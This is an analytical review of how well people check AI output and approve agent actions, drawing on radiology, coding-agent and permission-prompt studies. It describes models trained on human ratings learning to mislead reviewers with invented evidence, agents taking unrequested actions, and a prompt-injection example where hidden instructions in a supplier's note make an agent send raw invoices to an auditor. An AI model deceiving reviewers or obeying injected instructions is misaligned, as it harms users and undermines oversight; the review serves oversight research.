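Readers in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance could lead pathologists to miss cancers, and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

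Some of the effect of bad AI advice on doctors may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

Ambiguous images and wrong reference labels can also make automation bias look worse than it is. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants appeared to accept a wrong AI judgment in 15.6% of trials. The figure fell to 11.4% when the researchers left out ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when they also replaced the original labels with an independent radiologist standard. Half of the apparent over-reliance therefore came from these two problems.

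### Checking a drafted report

An AI draft changes the radiologist's job more than a mark does, because it covers the whole scan and the radiologist can sign it without changing a word. Radiologists already do similar work when they correct trainees' reports. AI drafts seem to need about as much checking as other reports. In a large chest X-ray study described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports.

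*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at an American hospital group reported using AI drafts in their ordinary work with 11,980 from before the drafts were available. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* covers an experiment by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues on 758 chest X-rays. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) used simulated drafts of chest CT reports, half of which contained one to three planted errors. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) tested editable drafts from an AI model that reads CT scans.

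| Study | Time without draft | Time with draft | Result for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, in Health Imaging | 34 seconds | 20 seconds | Sensitivity rose for some findings |
| Huang and colleagues | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | No difference when colleagues reviewed 800 reports |
| Acosta and colleagues | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | No significant difference |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | Not tested |

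Drafts cut the time per item by 16% to 50%. The smallest saving comes from Huang's study, the only one in the table done in ordinary hospital work. It is probably the most realistic figure, but radiologists in that study could choose whether to use the draft. If they used it mostly when it looked good, the true saving across all X-rays would be smaller. The largest saving is based on times the readers reported themselves. Huang's group later studied 52,230 CT scans and again found that drafts cut reporting time, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025).

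We know much less about the errors that radiologists leave in. Huang and colleagues didn't count the errors in the drafts, so they couldn't say what share survived. Radiologists later corrected 17 reports written with a draft and 16 written without one. With so few corrections, the data are consistent with anything from roughly half as many errors to twice as many when radiologists use drafts. The radiologists weren't signing drafts unread, since their edits to a typical chest X-ray report amounted to about 31 words for every 100 that the AI had written, although some of those edits may have been stylistic.

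Acosta and colleagues were better placed to test whether readers catch a draft's errors, because they knew which drafts contained planted ones. But they reported only the total number of significant errors in the final reports, which works out to about eight in 30 reports with a draft and 11 in 29 without. The study had three readers and 20 scans, too few to show that people catch these errors. One reader was slower on average with the drafts, and several of the researchers work for a company that develops radiology AI.

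AI drafts can also improve the finished report. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, reports that junior radiologists edited from a draft scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for reports that colleagues wrote without one. A senior radiologist still revised every report before it reached a patient.

### Do readers check less as they go on?

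Hong's group also found that five radiologists got faster as they read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* reports that their average time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds over the experiment. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* adds that they approved a growing share of drafts without edits, which the researchers suggest reflects growing confidence.

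If the drafts didn't improve over time, the radiologists must have changed how they reviewed them. They may have learned which differences in wording weren't worth correcting, or stopped checking as carefully. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

No published study appears to have tested whether tired or hurried radiologists rely more on an AI, but there are reasons to expect that they do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* notes that automation bias grows as checking becomes more complex, and checking is harder for someone who is short of sleep or time. In the night-shift experiment described earlier, tired readers were less accurate even though they took longer, so their own readings would have been a less reliable check on a draft.

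But an AI that is usually right might help tired radiologists more than rested ones. Tired radiologists could accept more of its errors and still make fewer errors overall than they would without it. To find out, researchers would need to give the same radiologists a mix of correct and faulty drafts before and after a long shift, with and without a time limit, and count the faults they left in.

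## How well do people check long AI outputs in the time they have?

A radiologist can check an AI's draft against the scan, but someone who asks an AI agent for a program often has only a description of what the program should do, and must work out where it might go wrong. Checking the program can take minutes or hours, and a faulty one may run smoothly while giving wrong results.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how often people catch such faults in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, and on two others it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a message explaining the problem. On the remaining two it had a silent fault, which passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples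 and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with usable results and noticed another four that they failed to fix. They readily found the obvious faults, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because they couldn't continue until the checks passed.

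The reviewers were also confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find the programs that need a second look. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was a little more informative, though only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. The 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

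Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Checks that could reveal the fault

One task was to add up the charges on members' accounts and subtract any refunds, but the program ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, nor would a general request for the agent to check its work. The program would even pass a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the balance should be zero.

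The researchers used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each review got.

| How far the review got | Programs with a silent fault |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

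Few of the misses were due to laziness, since participants did more than the compulsory checks on 65 of the 71 programs. Most misses happened because the checks participants ran could never have revealed the fault. Participants fixed the fault in 26 of the 35 programs where they had produced evidence of it, and in 2 of the other 36.

Participants fixed 51% of the silent faults in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first, after the researchers had shown them the results of their first three programs. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of those checks exposed the fault, and participants more often understood what they saw. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Most participants had also learned from their results that they had missed something, which most of the feedback in the search experiments described earlier did not show.

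Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This evidence is weak because those 11 cases came from six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent faults after an obvious failure than before one.

The 39% figure applies to these faults and isn't a general detection rate. Only one of 12 people fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, while nine of 12 fixed the refund fault. The agent's code was also faulty in two thirds of the tasks. Faults are probably far less common in ordinary work, so the prevalence effect might lower detection there. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more when the stakes were high.

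### Does spending longer help?

Participants decided for themselves when a program was finished. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs whose silent fault they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the program and testing it again after they found the fault. The differences between tasks also suggest that time alone isn't enough. People spent 8.7 minutes on the program with the back-to-back classes and almost never fixed it, but only 6.1 minutes on the one with the refunds, which they usually fixed.

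People who fixed a fault spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking while not typing, so a company that judges reviewers by their visible activity could penalise the better ones.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Several said they put finishing the task ahead of understanding the output when time was short. One described being "more mindless" when rushing, and another said they might not notice they were doing this when really busy. These accounts make it plausible that people check AI output less carefully when hurried, but the experiment, unlike the patent study, didn't vary the time available.

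Checking also takes effort, which may make it harder to sustain. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased developers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of code size or developer experience. The paper attributes this to having to check the AI's explanations as well as read the code. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they went through AI output line by line because they were accountable for it, and had to work harder as a result.

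### Wrong answers that sound right

AI companies often train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model can earn a higher rating by being right or by seeming right to a rater who doesn't have time to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

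Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, judged a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The reviewers saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

| What the model did | What its training rewarded | Time limit | Wrong outputs passed, before training | Wrong outputs passed, after training |
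|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions | Imitated ratings of similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answered questions | Imitated ratings of chatbots in general | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Wrote programs | Passing two simple tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. Reviewers checked the trained version's outputs no less diligently. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version than on programs from the original.

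The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on a few tests of their own, and some programs passed them all. Many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also had a program that passed every test they thought to run.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Reviewers had three minutes, enough to look up a few details at most. Other people had established the correct answers without a time limit, so careful readers could evidently find them. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so we can't tell how many more wrong answers people would have caught in five or ten minutes.

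This was an early result, from models far weaker than current ones, and the training behind it has since come under serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The software that scored the answers didn't see the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, but could still learn to be persuasive. They fixed these problems in only one of the three set-ups and made other changes, including using a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They also found that the original process had cut short about a third of the programming problems.

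Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that shortening texts is common in training and that human raters lack the time to check long sources. The critics seem to be right that the experiment isn't good evidence about well-run training. But they didn't repeat the human review, and the flaws they found don't change what those reviewers did. Reviewers who had three minutes to check each persuasive wrong answer accepted about two thirds of them as correct.

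No later study appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language in one test, which fits the original claim. But it didn't measure how well people with limited time catch wrong answers.

### Mistakes made early in a long task

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The mistake that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run, and its effects became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it.

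Reviewers might find this evidence if they read the whole record, but not if they read only the final result. However, an AI model did the tracing, and its confidence was high for fewer than half of its records. The model was also told that every run had failed, whereas a human reviewer has to decide whether anything went wrong at all. Reading the full record also takes time that the agent was supposed to save.

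### What happens to code review when output doubles

Software companies usually ask a second developer to review a code change before accepting it. AI has greatly increased the number of changes, so these companies are an early example of what happens when reviewers can't keep up.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The developers reached the target after ten months. Their code changes also got bigger, so they weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

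| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per change | 35 | 61 |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the company also had more developers, the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many changes for each reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so reviewers didn't double the number they examined closely.

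The share of code changes that no person had reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the company was accepting roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes.

A missing comment, like a high approval rate, doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless, and an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious problems. He and colleagues could measure only elapsed time, which includes waiting, and not how long people spent reading. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance or rejection than similar changes by the same developer in the same month. Among changes with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell sooner because more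 changes bypassed these reviews.

Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In June 2025, Faros AI reported on more than 10,000 developers. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, Faros found that teams using AI heavily accepted 98% more changes, took 91% longer over reviews and had 9% more bugs. These teams may differ from others in many other ways, and Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has a commercial interest in companies measuring these things.

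In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments. They argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

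### Why a steady revert rate proves little

Developers can revert (undo) a change that turns out to be bad. At the company that doubled its output, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, even as human review declined. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that reviewers were catching as many of the faults as before.

A revert, like a corrected radiology report, happens only if someone notices the problem. A silent fault like the ignored refunds could stay in a program for months. Developers also repair some faults with another change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with heavy AI use, while changes of all kinds rose 1.8-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones that reviewers had let through. Developers weren't disproportionately likely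 to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change, but the data didn't show which code each fix repaired.

The revert rate can also stay the same if the code improves while review gets worse. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 faults and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 20 get through. If better AI tools cut the faults to 25 but reviewers then catch only 20% of them, 20 still get through, even though the reviewers' sensitivity has fallen by two thirds.

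AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, keeping the company's overall checking effective while its human checking declined. Or the lost human reviews may never have caught many faults. The revert rate would be much the same in either case, so a company can't use it to measure how much protection its remaining human reviewers provide.

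## How well do people approve agent actions one at a time?

An approval prompt, unlike the review of a finished program, interrupts people during other work, usually for a decision on a single command.

Claude Code's prompt for running a program's tests is a typical approval request. As shown in Anthropic's documentation, it contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and a question about whether to proceed. Three of the user's four options approve the command: yes, yes without being asked again about such commands, and yes with an automated check taking over future decisions. The fourth, a plain no, makes the agent stop work.

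Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Users may not be able to tell from that line what they are approving. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives this example, examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reported incidents, and users' decisions to turn prompts off contributed to 80.

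Agents ask permission for only a small share of their actions. Claude Code can search or list files without asking, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user. But agents act so often that developers may still face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, according to Anthropic. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

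Nobody seems to have published how long developers look at each prompt in ordinary work. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took about 8 seconds on average. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), they took a median of 16 seconds with the simplest prompt tested. At those speeds, 200 prompts a day would take roughly half an hour to an hour.

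### One dangerous command among many safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of how people respond to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

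Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused six that the check allowed, so adding their decisions to the check would have raised the number blocked to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked about the same share throughout, which suggests that the late commands weren't harder to recognise.

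Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the apparent steep fall in attention may reflect differences between them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. Even with random placement, the groups might not be comparable, because only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could see a late command, and they may have been the fastest clickers.

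Suppose 80% of testers are careful and refuse 20% of dangerous commands, while the other 20% are hasty and refuse 5%. An early test of everyone would give a refusal rate of 17%. If only the hasty testers got past 50 prompts, a test after that point would give 5%, although nobody had become less careful. This example is extreme, but it shows that we can't tell from the published figures how much any one person's attention declined.

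Anthropic doesn't give the size of the late group either. Given the overall refusal rate, the group had at most about 300 testers. If it had only 50, the 5% would be two or three people.

The 13.6% figure is also hard to apply to ordinary work, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who noticed a command to delete everything might have reasonably assumed that the test environment was disposable. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it used the study to justify making automated checks the default in Claude Code. It reported how many dangerous commands the testers refused but not how many safe ones, so we can't tell how well they distinguished the two.

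People evidently let harmful actions through even when their own systems are at risk. Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. The comparison between the two modes is weak, because an AI model graded the harm and users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

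### Why people did better in other experiments

Yan asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny each of 18 actions in an AI assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants refused 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Excluding that call, participants refused about 68% of the actions the user hadn't requested.

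Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers into groups of 20 and varied what the prompt showed each group. Each volunteer got 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
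| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even participants shown the barest prompt refused 45% of the unsafe actions, over three times the rate in Anthropic's test. The prevalence effect may explain much of this difference. In the two smaller experiments, between 39% and 50% of the actions should have been refused, so participants soon learned to expect them. Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary work. Its testers saw one planted command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts, and they also had coding to do, while participants in the smaller experiments only had to decide on requests.

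Hossain's results also show that some bad approvals are not caused by inattention. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, however carefully they read.

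With the most information, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe actions as with the most basic prompt. Refusals rose by 31 percentage points for unsafe actions but only six for safe ones, so people weren't just more suspicious of everything. But they took twice as long and found the work considerably more demanding. Linking the relevant steps seemed to help compared with a plain log, though the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance.

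### Tired, in the habit, or trusting?

If Anthropic's testers did become less careful, they may have been tired or approving out of habit. They may also have learned to trust the agent, concluding from dozens of harmless prompts that the next would be harmless too.

Tiredness seems the least likely explanation, because answering 50 prompts at 8 to 16 seconds each takes only about 7 to 13 minutes. We can't rule it out, though, because the coding between prompts would have made the sessions longer, and in laboratories people's vigilance can decline within half an hour.

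Growing trust would have been partly reasonable. Using a standard rule, someone who starts with no information would estimate the chance that the next prompt is dangerous at 1 in 7 after five safe prompts, and at 1 in 52 after fifty. That might justify reading prompts less closely, but it wouldn't justify approving a clearly dangerous command after reading it. Trust and habit therefore probably both cause harm by leading people not to read the prompts.

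Each cause of inattention probably has a different remedy. A break should help a tired reviewer, an unfamiliar-looking prompt should interrupt a habit, and seeing the agent make a serious mistake should reduce trust. Anthropic does not report testing any of these.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners who use agents at work about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee found reading and approving each request exhausting. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

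In Salerno's survey, 76.6% also said they looked more closely at requests for writes, deletions or extra privileges. This is a sensible way to save attention only if people read enough of each prompt to notice which kind it is. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so they either missed the danger or didn't think it mattered in a test.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 reviewers over about seven months of 2025. Each assessed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public software projects. Code changes are larger than permission prompts, but the data allow a comparison of each person's earlier and later decisions. Reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their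 reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Tiredness within a session can't explain a shift over months. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects stayed flat or fell. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either.

Yu and colleagues favour habit over justified trust as the explanation for rising approvals, because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more. This argument isn't convincing, because someone with good reason to trust an agent would also inspect its work less closely, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. All four of the main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved. The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so a growing backlog may have contributed to the changes in approvals and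 comments.

Usage data from Claude Code fit the idea of learned trust somewhat better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

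That is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. Users often interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some did so because they had enough help to carry on alone. Agents that don't stop for approval also run for longer, which gives people more time to interrupt. Users who stay for 750 sessions probably liked the agent more than most from the start.

There is reasonable evidence that as people gain experience, they scrutinize agents' actions less, but little evidence that exhaustion is the main reason.

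### What a 97% approval rate can't tell us

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 report, and 97% according to its August report. The prompts and the people answering them had probably changed between the two reports, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people were getting more careless. By August, 62% of users had at some point turned off prompts altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

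An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness. In the OpenAI snapshot, an automated reviewer assessed the 720 actions that would have interrupted the user and approved 713 of them, or 99%. Boredom can't explain that rate, because the reviewer was software, and in separate tests it refused about 90% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It approved so many actions in ordinary use because nearly all of them were acceptable.

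An employer who sees only the approval rate may not be able to tell a careful user from a careless one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. The careful user refuses nine of them, along with 21 safe commands they didn't want. The careless user refuses one dangerous command and 29 safe ones. Both approve 97% of the commands, but the careless user lets through nine dangerous ones instead of one.

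### Why people push back on plans

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people who click through commands will still engage with a plan for the whole task. It doesn't show that people are 13 times better at catching danger in a plan, since they may reject safe plans too.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that careless approval depends more on what people are reviewing than on who is reviewing it.

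Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such incidents or concerns. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

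The contrast with plans may arise because a single command is too small a unit to review. A plan arrives less often and covers many actions, and users can compare it with what they wanted. A command may make sense only to someone who remembers what the agent did ten steps earlier.

Plans also explain more than prompts do, so their size may not be the main reason people engage with them. Hossain's participants judged single actions much better when the prompt explained the context. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without careful review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Prompts for individual actions might therefore get more attention if they gave people something specific to check.

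Reviewing only the plan would not have helped in the invoice example, because a plan to send the auditor summary totals would have been acceptable. To measure how much protection each kind of review gives, researchers would need to show the same dangerous step to some users in a plan and to others in an approval prompt, then count how many in each group refuse it.

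## Which findings from image reading carry over to AI review?

The English mammogram readers showed no significant loss of sensitivity over two-hour sessions, but they were qualified specialists who each had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year for the screening programme. They chose their own pace and breaks, and the cancer registry told their centres about cancers that appeared later. A developer whose agent keeps interrupting with approval prompts has none of these advantages, so the English result is no reason to expect the developer to stay attentive.

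Other medical findings depend less on such conditions. The table compares image reading with AI review and notes what each feature means for those findings.

| Feature | Reading scans | Reviewing AI output | Effect on the medical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Screening readers set their own; on-call radiologists face a queue | Prompts interrupt other work; finished outputs can wait | Undermines steady sensitivity for prompts, less so for finished outputs |
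| Uniformity of items | One kind of image, a few diseases | Anything from a one-line command to a long program | Undermines any fixed time per item or caseload |
| Rarity of faults | About one woman in 100 has cancer | Usually rare, at an unknown rate | Supports the prevalence effect |
| Learning of misses | Audits and later cancers reveal some | A silent fault may never come to light | Undermines steady sensitivity |
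| Training | Qualifications and a minimum yearly caseload | Often none | Undermines steady sensitivity |
| Stakes for the reviewer | A patient's health, and perhaps a lawsuit | From nothing to the reviewer's own files or job | Undermines steady sensitivity where little is at stake |
| Starting point | The image, sometimes with an AI's marks | The machine's answer | Supports automation bias; undermines results from unaided reading |
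| Origin of the item | A scanner | A system that may have learned to win approval | Suggests that reviewers could miss more than radiologists do |

Professional training isn't enough to make someone a reliable reviewer of AI text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The Boston radiologists caught 70% of cancers in their ordinary work, but the tasks may not be equally hard, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of moving from scans to text.

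Reviewers of AI output may also have mixed motives. A radiologist reads a scan on someone else's behalf, but a person who approves an agent's action usually wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such users must pursue their own goal while judging each step and foreseeing its consequences.

Starting from a machine's answer improved detection in the MASAI trial, but that benefit may not extend to open-ended questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors working through written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little from it because they couldn't tell when it was right. This is a single trial, however, and the model was far weaker than current ones.

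Scans can't be used to study how training a model for approval affects its reviewers, because nobody trains a scanner to produce images that radiologists will approve. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after a model was trained this way. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often. Flaws in their training process make the size of the effect doubtful for current models.

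### Likely to carry over: severe haste and rare faults

Hurried reviewers did worse on CT scans, slides of cells and patent applications. These tasks are very different, but in each one the reviewer has to find something and may run out of time before finding it. The same is true of reviewing a long AI answer.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses an AI model as the reviewer to illustrate the problem. The model checked drafts of companies' financial figures and could look up one line of the original accounts at a time. It caught none of the planted faults with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment involved no people, but a person with time to check only one figure faces much the same limit.

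The effect of rarity also has support outside radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students did slightly worse than a single student, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make. Adding reviewers may therefore not help if they all expect to find nothing.

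Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 226 people to label 150 pictures of galaxies, which an AI had passed on to humans, as smooth or non-smooth. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people recognised 86% of the rare non-smooth ones but only 62% of the smooth ones. With an even mix, people recognised 72% of the smooth ones.

Expectations may explain the difference. Epping's students knew that only one cell in ten was cancerous. Nobody told Pesenti's participants the mix of cases or whether their answers were right. The researchers suggest that long runs of the same answer made these participants doubt their judgement. Most people who review AI output know from experience that it is usually fine, which puts them closer to Epping's students. A reviewer who sees only the cases an AI flagged as doubtful may instead expect many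 faults and raise too many false alarms.

Both experiments used pictures and people without expert training, so we can't infer from them how large the effect is for people reading text. In Anthropic's tester study, most people approved a single dangerous command among many safe ones, which is consistent with a large effect.

### Uncertain: long sessions and long shifts

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their finding of steady sensitivity to apply to other scans and tissue samples that experts read at their own pace, but warn against assuming it applies to other work. Norwegian readers found fewer cancers late in a session, while English readers showed no clear drop. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that both groups may have raised their decision threshold as they went on, but that the English readers may have started with a lower one.

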